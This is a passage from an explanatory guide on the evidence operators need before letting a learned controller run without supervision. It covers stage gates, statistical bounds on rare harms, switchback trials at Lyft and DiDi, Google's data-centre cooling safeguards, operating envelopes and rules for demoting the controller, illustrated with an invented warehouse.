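The operator needs a stage gate to decide whether a controller that has performed well for a few weeks under supervision should run without a supervisor. A stage gate is a written statement of the evidence that would justify the move. It specifies a performance measure, a harm measure, a minimum amount of exposure that includes disruptions, and the people who must sign.

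The operator should set the criteria for giving the controller more authority before the data arrive, because almost any month of results contains something encouraging. A team that compares two identical controllers on 20 unrelated measures, using the usual 5% significance test for each, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Checking a single measure too often causes the same problem. A manager who tests the accumulated results every day for 20 days has about a 25% chance of seeing a significant difference between identical controllers at least once.

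Operators can check results before a test ends if the gate sets a stricter threshold for early checks in advance. *Dynamic Causal Effects Evaluation in A/B Testing with a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2020) describes such a test on a ride-hailing platform, in which researchers compared a running statistic with a rejection boundary. The new dispatch strategy could assign a ride to a nearby driver who had almost finished another. By the end of day 12, the two-week test showed a significant gain in drivers' income. The researchers also ran an A/A test, which compares the old strategy with itself. Any difference comes from chance or faulty measurement, so an operator can use an A/A test to check the method before the learned controller sends any commands.

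### A gate for the invented warehouse

The operator of the invented warehouse wants to stop having a supervisor watch the six-second robot assignments. The gate might look like this:

| Part of the gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Change in authority | Robot assignments move from supervised execution to bounded autonomy, with the same robots, permitted actions and guards |
| Performance | In a ten-day trial against the old dispatch software, at least 30 more containers an hour at the low end of the 95% interval; every station gets at least 90% of its containers on time |
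| Serious harm | In the 30 days after the trial, no robot touches a person, and the controller causes no stoppage longer than 30 minutes |
| Lesser harm | No more late jobs than under the old software; each time the supervisor stops the controller counts as a failure, unless a replay shows that nothing would have gone wrong |
| Guard test | The guards block all of 300 planted dangerous commands |
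| Minimum exposure | 30 picking days on one unchanged version, with at least 100 robot failures, 40 blocked aisles, five order surges and three lost sensor feeds |
| Signatures | The operations manager, the safety manager and a shift supervisor, any of whom can refuse |
| If the controller misses a requirement | It stays under supervision, and the 30 days restart after the fix |

Each time the supervisor stops the controller, the stop counts against it, because nobody will be there to intervene once it has more authority. The supervisor also signs off on the decision, since she knows how often she nearly stopped the controller but didn't. The engineers who built it supply the evidence but don't sign off.

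A sensor feed fails about once every 20 days, so there is only about a one-in-five chance of at least three failures in 30 days. The engineers will probably have to cut the feed on purpose, at a quiet time and with the supervisor ready.

Restarting the count after each change stops the operator from approving a version that has hardly run, but it also gives engineers a reason to put off small repairs. The count could therefore continue after a change if the new version makes the same decisions as the old one on all the logged data.

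### What thirty clean days can show

If a serious event has probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The invented warehouse makes 12,000 assignments a day, so thirty days without a serious event contain 360,000 assignments. For that number, the formula gives an upper bound of one serious event in 120,000 assignments, which still allows one every ten days.

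The 360,000 assignments aren't independent tests either. Two decisions made six seconds apart deal with nearly the same queues, and a frozen sensor feed affects every decision until someone repairs it. Counting days is safer. Thirty days without a serious event put an upper bound of about 10% on the daily chance of one, and a single event in that period would raise the bound to about 15%.

Showing that the incident rate is below one in 1,000 days takes about 3,000 days without an incident, or more than eight years. The operator will have changed the policy, the racks and probably the robots long before then. The observed days may also be too similar. Thirty quiet days in February provide little evidence about the weeks before Christmas.

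If a danger arises only during a particular disruption, only those disruptions count as trials. After a feed has been lost three times without harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next loss causes harm is still 63%. Lowering that bound below 10% requires 29 losses without harm, which would take about 580 days to occur naturally.

### Closing the gap

The operator can't wait eight years, so other evidence, such as tests of the guards, has to support the claim that serious harm is rare. If the guards block all 300 planted commands, the upper bound on their failure rate is about 1%. Suppose the policy's own first choices, logged before the mask and guards, also contain no dangerous commands for 30 days. The upper bound on the share of days with a dangerous command is then about 10%. If each of those days has one such command, a dangerous command would get past the guards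 on at most about 0.1% of days, or one day in 1,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the controller would have had no accidents in the 30 days even without the guards. A record of 30 days without an accident doesn't show this, because the guards may have prevented several, and the calculation would then count their effect twice. Each of the two bounds also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so we can be only about 90% confident that both hold.

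The calculation fails if the policy and the guards rely on the same bad data. For example, one aisle closure in 20 reaches the warehouse's records late. If the engineers enter all their planted closures on time, the test won't reveal this weakness. With a 5% failure rate, the combined bound rises to one harmful command in 200 days.

The operator needs less evidence if it limits the harm a mistake can do. If the worst possible result is a half-hour stoppage, the operator loses about 300 containers of output. Even if the daily chance of a stoppage is at its 10% upper bound, the average loss is 30 containers a day, or 0.25% of output. Thirty clean days may be enough to accept that risk, but they are nowhere near enough if the same mistake could crush someone's foot. To prevent that injury, the operator has to rely on the trucks' scanners and brakes, which have their own tests.

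Simulation provides the missing exposure quickly. A digital twin that runs 500 times faster than real time can simulate 3,000 days in six, and the engineers can include as many lost feeds as they like. However, the resulting bound applies to simulated days, so it is only as good as the twin's model of what causes harm.

### A statistical gate for leaving the simulator

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, turn simulated tests into a formal decision to deploy a policy, reject it or abstain. The operator first writes a "deployment contract", which lists the conditions the policy must handle, the highest acceptable chance of failure and the fallback controller. In their experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% stressful. A policy counted as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of them. The method then works as follows:

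1. Software searches the simulated conditions for the boundary between those the policy handles and those in which it fails. It concentrates on conditions that are likely under the contract.
2. A neural network turns the results into a risk score between 0 and 1.
3. Engineers calculate the same score for about 500 other policies, whose safety they have measured in fresh simulations. The unsafe policies that scored too low determine a safety margin.
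4. The rule is to deploy the policy if its score plus the margin is at most 0.05, and to reject it if the score alone is above 0.05. Otherwise the rule is to abstain, which leaves the fallback in control.

For example, with a margin of 0.02, a policy that scores 0.02 passes, one that scores 0.04 leads to an abstention, and one that scores 0.07 fails.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper mill and a standard simulated chemical plant. On average, 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method. It reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies.

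In these experiments, the mathematical guarantee sets a 10% limit on the chance that a policy is both unsafe and approved. An operator wants to know the chance that an approved policy is unsafe, which can be much higher. Suppose the method judges 1,000 policies and approves 200, of which 90 are unsafe. False approvals make up 9% of all judgements, so the guarantee holds, but 45% of the approved policies are unsafe. The measured 4.4% is closer to what the operator wants, though it comes from two simulators and is not a guarantee.

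The guarantee can hold even when the formula gives a margin of zero. With 500 calibration policies, this happens whenever fewer than 50 are unsafe, because approving every policy would still keep false approvals to about 10%.

It also rests on four assumptions. The least realistic is that the candidate comes from the same process as the calibration policies, as if drawn at random. A team that trains 50 policies and submits the best one breaks this assumption, and choosing the best is normal practice. The others are that engineers use separate data for the search, the network and the calibration, that the network doesn't change during calibration, and that the acceptable chance of failure is below 50%. These are easier to satisfy but require many training runs. Besides the 500 calibration policies, the researchers used 200 more to train the network. At a little over a day per run, the invented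 warehouse would need about 800 machine-days, although it could train many policies at once.

The results also depend on how closely the contract matches actual conditions. When conditions differed from the contract by 30%, false approvals rose to 19.4%, or 9.2% with regular recalibration. Jang and colleagues recommend combining the method with shadow running and checks on the simulator's accuracy. The method therefore suits an early gate, before the controller gets any authority on the site.

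The option to abstain would be useful in later gates too. If only two sensor feeds fail during the warehouse's 30 days, there is too little evidence to pass or fail the controller. When a gate allows only those two results, the people signing it are under pressure to count missing evidence in the controller's favor.

### Comparing the controller with what it replaces

Performance is easier to establish than rare harm because operators can measure it every hour. The difficulty is estimating how the site would have performed without the learned controller, which operators can do in three main ways.

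| Trial design | Invented example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Split site | The learned controller runs the northern stations and the old software runs the southern ones | The two halves affect each other |
| Alternating time blocks, or switchback | Each controller runs the whole floor for four hours at a time | One controller inherits the state the other left behind |
| Before and after | The old software runs until June and the learned controller afterwards | Other things change too |

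Comparing a learned controller in one half of a warehouse with the existing controller in the other can be badly misleading if the halves share robots. Suppose the learned controller runs the north half and keeps robots that would otherwise have gone south. The north delivers 330 containers an hour and the south 270, so the learned controller looks 22% better, although the site still delivers 600. Splitting by building avoids this, but few operators have enough similar buildings for the differences between them to average out.

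*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) concludes that field applications outside games, robotics and language models are rare, and that few are adequately documented. Two of the better published examples of live trials come from ride-hailing, where assigning drivers to riders resembles assigning robots to jobs.

### Switching the whole market at Lyft

Lyft's learned method estimates how much a driver can expect to earn from a given place and time, and uses these estimates to decide which driver should take which rider. It keeps updating the estimates as it runs. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) explains why Lyft couldn't test the method on half of its users. Better matching would spread drivers more evenly across the city, which would also help the other half and bias the comparison.

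Instead, they switched the method on and off for everyone in a region. In a simplified version of their schedule, a random draw decides which method runs in the first hour of each pair of hours, and the other method runs in the second. The pattern is reversed the following week, so over the two weeks each method runs once in every hour of the week. Each region has its own draw, and the researchers discard the data from just before and just after each switch.

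After a switch, most measures took two to three hours to settle. The team needed blocks longer than four hours to measure the settled effect, which meant fewer blocks a week and a longer trial.

The experiment covered all of Lyft's regions. The share of ride requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%, cancellations by riders fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft introduced the method everywhere in 2021 because of these results. The design is convincing, but all the researchers except one university co-author were current or former Lyft employees, and the published table gives no margins of error. The widely quoted gain of more than $30 million a year comes from Lyft's internal models, so it is less direct evidence than the 13% fall in unfilled requests.

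### Two answers from DiDi

DiDi, another ride-hailing company, tested a learned dispatcher in five cities for two weeks, switching every three hours. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) reports these changes compared with the usual method:

| City | Population | Driver income, % | Completed trips as a share of requests, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | +1.98 | +0.26 |
| II | High | +1.26 | +0.68 |
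| IV | Medium | +0.28 | +0.45 |
| V | Low | −0.74 | −0.82 |
| VI | Low | +0.15 | −1.10 |
| Weighted average | | +1.34 | +0.42 |

The new method did worse than the old one in City V, which the average doesn't show. An operator that required the new method to pass a test in each city would have kept the old one there. The researchers suggest that supply and demand are sparse in small cities, so a short-sighted method already works well there.

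The data include about 12 million ride requests, but each city had only about 112 three-hour blocks. Because rain or a football match affects thousands of requests in the same block, the margin of error depends more on the number of blocks than on the number of requests. The request count therefore overstates the evidence, as does the warehouse's count of 360,000 assignments. The published table doesn't include the margin of error.

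DiDi then fully deployed the method in one large city. To estimate how that city would have done under the old method, the researchers combined results from 36 nearby cities that still used it, weighting them to track the large city's earlier results. The estimated gain was about 5.3%.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* attributes some of the gap between the two results to the three-hour blocks, which tend to miss long-term effects. For example, suppose a benefit builds up steadily over three hours after the new method starts, then fades steadily over three hours after it stops. With three-hour blocks, both methods get half the benefit on average, so the trial shows no difference. Six-hour blocks would show half the benefit, and discarding the first three hours of each block would show all of it.

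But the 5.3% may also be too high. The full launch began in late December, when holidays disrupt travel, and the result comes from a single city after a short time. It is also based on an undisclosed mixture of measures, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1.34% gain in income. The switchback probably gives a cautious estimate, while a local event could distort the 5.3% in either direction.

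The invented warehouse can use Lyft's approach on a smaller scale. Its 20-hour picking day divides into five four-hour blocks. Engineers randomly choose which controller runs in each block one day and swap the controllers the next, which gives each controller 25 blocks in ten days. They discard the first hour of each block, by which time most jobs left by the other controller should be finished.

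If hourly output typically varies by 30 containers from block to block, the margin of error is about 17 containers an hour, so a measured gain of 60 would pass the gate easily. Measuring a 1% gain to within 1% would take nearly 80 days. The trial also reduces output, because the old software handles 60 fewer containers an hour. Running it half the time for ten days means handling about 6,000 fewer containers.

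### Cooling two buildings on alternate days

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The learned controller ran the cooling plant for several university buildings and for a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It alternated daily with Trane's rule-based controller for about three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran once on each day of the week every fortnight.

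The researchers dropped the two hours after each handover so that neither controller got credit for water the other had cooled. The three-day heating trial described earlier did not guard against differences in starting conditions in this way. The researchers also compared the two controllers only during hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Otherwise, a controller that happened to run on cooler days would have looked more efficient.

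The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the savings over an average, untuned plant might be larger. The savings were smaller when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because equipment near its maximum leaves the controller fewer options. The trials took place between seasons, so the controller may save less in a hot summer.

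The policy also changed during the trial because it retrained every day. Its savings grew over time, which Luo and colleagues suggest could be due to more data, software fixes or autumn weather. Basing the gate on the three-month average would therefore mean approving a version that the operator no longer runs. If a controller keeps learning, the gate also has to cover the retraining process, including what happens if a new version does worse.

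In the harm results, the learned controller kept within the limits on temperatures and other measurements about as often as the rule-based one. Both sometimes broke the limits, some of which were too tight. A gate that allowed no violations would have failed both controllers, so for lesser harms it is usually fairer to judge the learned controller against the existing method. For injuries, the operator should set an absolute limit.

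### The crash figures from Interstate 24

Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before and the year after the variable speed limits started on 20 June 2023. They counted the signs as active when the nearest one showed a limit below its maximum. They ran the earlier year's radar data through the algorithm to work out when the signs would have been active.

| Crashes a month | Year before | Year after | Change |
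|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier crash | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The paper's headline is a 26% reduction in the crash rate. The total didn't fall, and the 26% appears to come from adding the 14% decrease to the 12% increase. Percentages with different starting points don't add up in this way. If crashes with the signs active had grown as much as the others, there would have been 20.7 a month. The actual 15.8 is about 24% lower:

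$$1-\frac{15.8/18.4}{26.5/23.6} \approx 0.24$$

This calculation assumes that the two kinds of crash would have grown at the same rate without the signs. Traffic grew by 6.6%, and if crashes had grown only in line with traffic, the reduction would be 19%.

The 24% reduction is also statistically uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 41% if the crashes are treated as independent events. Secondary crashes fell by half, which is less likely to be due to chance alone, but there was no comparison group. The corridor project also includes signs that close lanes around a blockage, and these could prevent secondary crashes too.

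Another weak point is that crashes were sorted into active and inactive using a reconstruction for one year and actual sign records for the other. If the two methods differ enough to put 1.5 crashes a month in the wrong group in the second year, the reduction could fall from 24% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Even a firm result wouldn't show that the learned policy made the road safer. The rule-based method ran the signs for most of that year, and the learned policy for only about the last three and a half months. The researchers pooled the two periods to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects, so the figures are evidence about having variable speed limits, whichever method sets them. The case for the learned policy over the rules rests on its faster reactions and more accurate warnings.

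A switchback trial could compare the two methods' crash rates directly, but at about 16 crashes a month with the signs active, it would need about 15 years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. The test for giving the learned policy more authority would therefore have to use a more common event, such as hard braking measured by the roadside cameras, along with evidence that less hard braking on this road means fewer crashes.

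## Bounded autonomy, in which the controller acts alone within written limits

Under bounded autonomy, nobody watches the controller's decisions as it makes them. A supervisor would have noticed, for example, that a third of the robots were out for repair and paid closer attention that day. Software now has to recognise such days, so the operator has to write an operating envelope beforehand, a document that states where and when the controller may run, what it may do there, and which events switch it off.

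### Writing the envelope

Software has to be able to measure every limit. "Normal demand" can't trigger a switch to the fallback controller, but "more than 350 jobs waiting" can. The limits should also stay inside the conditions that the controller met during its trials, because the evidence for the stage gate came from those conditions. A first envelope for the invented warehouse's six-second robot assignments might look like this:

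| Part of the envelope | Invented warehouse |
|---|---|
| Site and hours | This building, 08:00 to 16:00 on weekdays, when an engineer is present; at other times a supervisor watches the controller |
| Conditions | At least 50 of the 60 robots working; no more than 350 jobs waiting; no more than one aisle closed; station counts less than 30 seconds old |
| Permitted actions | Take one of the 40 longest-waiting jobs, or hold the robot for up to 30 seconds; no changes to a trip that has started |
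| Rate limits | No more than four assignments a minute to any station; no more than two holds in a row for any robot |
| Events that switch to the old dispatch software | Any condition above fails; the oldest job has waited 40 minutes; a decision takes more than six seconds; two robots report the same position; anyone presses an emergency stop |
| Person called | The engineer on shift, who must confirm before the controller resumes |

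Rate limits are easy to forget because each command they block may be harmless on its own, but they help when one fault repeats. In the earlier example of a blank count, the controller sent 30 robots to station 5 in the three minutes before the supervisor noticed. With a limit of four robots a minute, it would have sent only 12.

A limit that is too tight will block good decisions. Each station normally gets 1.25 assignments a minute. If these arrived at random, a limit of three a minute would take effect about 18 times an hour across the eight stations, a limit of four about four times, and a limit of five about once. Real assignments may cluster more or less than random ones, so engineers should test the limit on old logs first.

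The limits also have to be compatible with each other. The old dispatch software makes nine assignments a minute with all 60 robots, but only about 7.5 with 50. If it needs a minute to take over when the oldest job has waited 40 minutes, it has four minutes left before the 45-minute deadline, which is enough to assign 30 jobs with 50 robots. If the limits let the controller run with only 30 robots, the old software could assign just 18 jobs in that time.

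Very narrow limits have drawbacks too. Aisles close about twice a day in the invented warehouse, so a rule that let the controller act only when every aisle was open would cause about two extra handovers a day, each of which could go wrong. It would also distort the results, because if the controller hands every difficult hour to the old software, its own average improves and the old software's gets worse, even if neither has changed. Engineers should therefore report the controller's performance alongside the share of time it was in control, and also record performance for the whole day.

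### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data centre cooling system went from giving advice to direct control, and its developers published an unusually clear list of its safeguards. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and its AI company, DeepMind, built in 2016 to recommend settings for the cooling equipment. Operators checked the recommendations and carried them out, and learned some new practices from them, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But they told the developers that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the software could make similar savings without the manual work.

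The direct-control version, announced in August 2018, repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies its safety constraints.
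4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions against a separate set of constraints and carries them out.

The networks learn to predict results, and the software searches for the best action, whereas the Interstate 24 policy sets a speed limit directly from traffic measurements. Gamble and Gao don't describe their method as reinforcement learning, so the method's record is only indirect evidence about controllers trained with reinforcement learning.

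They list eight safety mechanisms, grouped here by when each one applies:

| When it applies | Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions that the software isn't confident about |
| Before an action | Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again at the data centre |
| During operation | Continuous monitoring | Looks for violations of the safety constraints |
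| During operation | Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software in contact with the equipment |
| When control changes hands | Automatic failover | Moves the system to a neutral state after a violation |
| When control changes hands | Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| When control changes hands | Rules and heuristics | Run the cooling when the AI is off |
| When control changes hands | Human override | Lets operators leave AI control at any time, and takes priority over the AI's actions |

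Half of the list deals with taking control away from the AI. Constant communication matters because the decisions come from outside the building. If the link failed unnoticed, the plant might run for hours on settings chosen for weather that had since changed.

Uncertainty estimates are especially useful when a system searches for its actions. Gamble and Gao say the software has billions to choose from. If the networks greatly underestimated the energy use of one action in a million, a billion actions would include a thousand such errors, and a search for the lowest energy use would tend to pick one of them. Discarding actions with uncertain predictions removes many of these errors, as long as the estimated uncertainty is higher when the predictions are wrong.

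Gamble and Gao confined direct control to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. A narrower range makes sense after an advisory stage because operators no longer review each action before it happens.

The company reported that savings rose from 12% when direct control began to about 30% over nine months. This is a reduction in the energy needed for each unit of cooling, not in the data centre's total electricity use, and it is measured against a baseline from before AI control. Changes in weather, equipment or computing load could therefore account for some of the gain. One operator described how the software learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water, which suggests that the savings depend on the season. The published graph also plots a "trailing twelve-month" figure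 for a system that had run for only months, so it is unclear which period each point covers.

Savings were 9% and 13% in the trials with Trane, which alternated controllers daily. The comparison is fairer, but the buildings and the baseline were different, so these results neither confirm nor refute the 30% figure. Public follow-up measurements of the data-centre system seem scarce.

### Watching for drift

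The training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the period in Google's graph, and Gamble and Gao credit the extra data for the improvement. A controller can also get worse if its site changes and its training doesn't keep up. Engineers call such changes drift and look for them in the inputs, such as the share of jobs that go to each station, and in the outcomes, such as deliveries per hour.

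If the inputs in the invented warehouse change but deliveries hold steady, the policy still works, but in conditions that nobody tested. Engineers should run the new mix of jobs in the digital twin before the mix changes further. If deliveries fall while the inputs look the same, the cause is probably something that the controller doesn't observe, such as worn wheels or a group of new pickers.

Deliveries may fall because the policy has become unsuitable or because the whole site has slowed down. To find out which, the operator can keep running the old dispatch software for one four-hour block a week. If both methods are doing worse, the site is the likely cause. The block reduces weekly output by 240 containers, or about 0.3%. The comparison is also slow, because after ten weeks the old software's average is still uncertain by about 20 containers an hour.

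### Retraining and widening the limits

Engineers may respond to drift by retraining the policy on recent data, but the result is a new policy. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings and starting point, and can produce a poor policy without any sign of a problem. Retraining might improve the work at station 8 but worsen some of the work at station 2 that had gone well for a year.

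The operator should therefore treat each retrained version as a new release. It should go through shadow running, as new versions do on Interstate 24, and be tested on every disruption scenario that the old version passed. Engineers should also keep the old version ready and check that it still works with the current data feeds. Otherwise they may discover during an emergency that they can't switch back to it.

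Once a version has run well for long enough, the operator can widen one limit at a time. The invented warehouse might extend the hours to the whole picking day, then add weekends, then increase the fleet from 60 robots to 70. If the operator extended the hours and added robots in the same week, and jams doubled, engineers couldn't easily tell which change was responsible. Widening the limits in sequence also tests the changes together, because the extra robots join a floor where the controller already runs late in the evening, when fewer technicians are there to clear breakdowns.

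A second building needs its own written limits. Its aisles, data feeds and old software will differ, so a limit set for the first building, such as four assignments a minute, may not suit the second. When several buildings use the same policy, they shouldn't all install a new version on the same day. If they did, a fault that took a week to appear would affect every building at once, and none would still be running the old version for comparison.

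### Taking authority away

The operator should write the rules for demoting the controller at the same time as the limits within which it acts alone. By the time performance slips, managers will have given the supervisor other work and may be reluctant to bring her back. A good reason to doubt that the evidence for promoting the controller still applies should be enough to demote it, even though promotion requires good evidence that it can work alone.

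| Trigger in the invented warehouse | Response |
|---|---|
| A robot touches a person, or a dangerous command gets past the guards | Switch the controller off and return it to shadow running until engineers have fixed the cause |
| The old software takes over three times in a week for the same reason | Return to supervised execution |
| Deliveries average less than 585 an hour over a week | Return to supervised execution |
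| The share of decisions changed by the guards is double its level at release | Reverse the latest widening of the envelope and investigate within two days |

The figure of 585 depends on how much deliveries vary by chance. Suppose the controller now runs for the whole picking day, seven days a week, and normally delivers 600 containers an hour. Output varies by about 30 from one four-hour block to the next, so the average of a week's 35 blocks varies by about five.

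| Threshold, deliveries an hour | False demotions if nothing has changed | Chance of catching a real fall to 580 in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| 585 | About one in 12 years | 84% |
| 590 | A little more than one a year | 98% |

These figures treat the blocks as independent. In practice, a week of bad weather or staff illness affects many blocks together, so false demotions would be more common.

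Suppose a new customer's heavier goods slow the robots down. Deliveries average 597 an hour in the first week and 579 in the second. The controller returns to supervised execution on Monday morning, before anyone knows the cause. The engineers then find that a third of the trips carry the heavier goods and take about 40 seconds longer, which explains the whole drop.

The controller keeps running while they investigate. At 579 containers an hour, it is still well ahead of the old software's usual 540. The heavy goods would slow the old software too, so switching the controller off would make the loss worse. A danger to people calls for switching it off, because preventing another mistake matters much more than lost throughput.

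The engineers add the slower trips to the digital twin, retrain the policy and put the new version through the gate. The new version may recover only part of the loss, because heavier goods slow the trips under any dispatching method. The operator may then have to lower the threshold, but the people who signed the original gate should approve the new figure, because a threshold that managers can lower whenever output slips will never trigger.

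### What is known about live warehouses

It is hard to tell how many warehouses already give learned controllers this much authority. ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?* quotes Paul Miller of the research firm Forrester, who says that most physical automation in factories and logistics isn't autonomous at all. People control it remotely, he says, or it follows laboriously programmed instructions. The article also reports that the delivery company DHL passed 500 million picks with mobile robots from Locus Robotics, but that number doesn't show what kind of software decided where the robots went.

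Amazon says it expects DeepFleet, its AI model for coordinating warehouse robots, to improve the fleet's travel time by 10% (Francis, *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot*, 1 July 2025). Amazon's announcement gives no baseline, test method or margin of error, so the 10% is a company claim rather than an independent measurement.

Even if the 10% cut in travel time is accurate, deliveries would rise by less than 10%, because robots also spend time loading and waiting. Suppose robots in the invented warehouse spend three minutes of each six-minute trip moving. Cutting that time by 10% saves 18 seconds a trip, which raises deliveries by about 5% if the pickers can keep up.

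*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon Robotics, evaluates how well four models forecast robot movements. The researchers kept seven days of records from seven warehouse floors out of training, then had each model predict the next 60 seconds from various starting points. One measure was congestion delay, the share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way. A trip that takes 100 seconds, but would take 80 if robots could pass through one another, has a congestion delay of 20%.

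The model with the most accurate congestion forecast, trained on about five million robot-hours, mainly uses information about what is close to each robot. Its forecast was off by 3.4%, so if the true delay were 20%, it would predict about 19.3% or 20.7%. A much larger model that treated the whole floor as an image was off by 187%, and some of its simulated robots jumped long distances from one second to the next.

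These results support the forecasts but not the 10% gain. The researchers name congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and rescheduling as possible applications, and hope eventually to use what the models learn outside simulation. The model learned from traffic under Amazon's existing software, so its forecasts might become less accurate once a routing system used them to send robots along different routes.

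Symbotic and the online grocer Ocado also have large robot fleets in live warehouses. Independent measurements of what a learned controller contributes there seem scarce. Symbotic and MIT researchers tested learned priorities together, but only in simulation.

### A survey of warehouse AI

A survey published in November 2026 suggests that warehouse managers expect software to make many more decisions by itself. The MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics and Mecalux, a warehouse technology company, surveyed nearly 2,000 professionals in 21 countries. *Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational Decisions by 2028* (Maritime Logistics Professional, 2026) reports that 57% of organisations expect AI to make or carry out over a quarter of their day-to-day warehouse decisions on its own by 2028.

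The survey covers generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. It doesn't measure how many warehouses use reinforcement learning to direct robots, but the limits it found on AI agents' authority resemble an operating envelope. Agents could act without human approval on inventory movements in 51% of agentic applications and on data corrections in 42%. Only 22% allowed them to make commitments to customers, and 12% to make financial decisions. The most common arrangement was for AI to work within defined limits while employees monitored it and could step in. This would count as supervised execution if the employees watch continuously and as bounded autonomy if they respond only to exceptions.

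There is less evidence of benefits. Respondents reported at least moderate improvement in 81% of agentic applications, but significant, quantified and documented gains in only 36%. Where they could estimate the gain, it was typically about 20% on the main measure. About three-quarters of all the applications had been at their current stage for less than a year.

Organisations with comprehensive, actively enforced AI governance were twice as likely to report significant, documented gains from agentic AI (46% compared with 23%). The survey's report describes this as an association, not proof of cause. Part of the difference may come from counting only documented gains, since organisations with strict governance are more likely to require staff to document results and could therefore report more gains even if their AI performed no better.

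Mecalux also has a commercial interest in the subject. MIT CTL (2026) describes another joint project, in which the two organisations developed software to optimise stock levels across warehouses. Their survey may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for other evidence. MH&L News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations* reports a survey of 1,000 senior executives by the consultancy Capgemini, in which only 22% of organisations had piloted or implemented AI agents in their supply chains. In the MIT and Mecalux survey, 56% reported large-scale or fully integrated use of agentic AI. Both figures may be accurate, because the surveys asked different people about different parts of the business, but neither is a reliable estimate of how common autonomous control is.

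The Capgemini survey also found that the share of organisations expecting a fully automated supply chain within three to five years fell from 37% in 2025 to 25%. Respondents could expect AI to make a quarter of warehouse decisions and still doubt that it will soon make all the decisions in a supply chain.

### The fire at Erith

In July 2021, three robots collided at Ocado's automated warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots travel close together on top of a grid of stacked storage boxes. Ocado attributed the fire that followed to the collision. That leaves open why the robots collided and whether a learned controller was involved. Hand-written software can also send two robots to the same place, and a damaged wheel can leave a robot in another's path whatever the software commands.

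If a bad command caused the collision, limits on the distance between robots, or on the number working in one part of the grid, might have prevented it. If a mechanical fault caused it, written limits could only have reduced the damage that followed, for example by requiring the controller to stop nearby robots and call staff at the first sign of contact. Whether a damaged robot catches fire and whether the fire can be put out depend on the batteries and the building's fire protection.

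Operators can test their own envelopes against an incident like this even when they don't know its cause. The invented warehouse's envelope would fail. It switches to the old software if two robots report the same position or someone presses an emergency stop, but neither rule would apply if two robots collided while reporting positions half a metre apart, with nobody nearby to press the stop. The operator should add a rule for any robot that stops unexpectedly within a metre of another. The response should also stop nearby robots, because the old dispatch software could otherwise send more into the same aisle.
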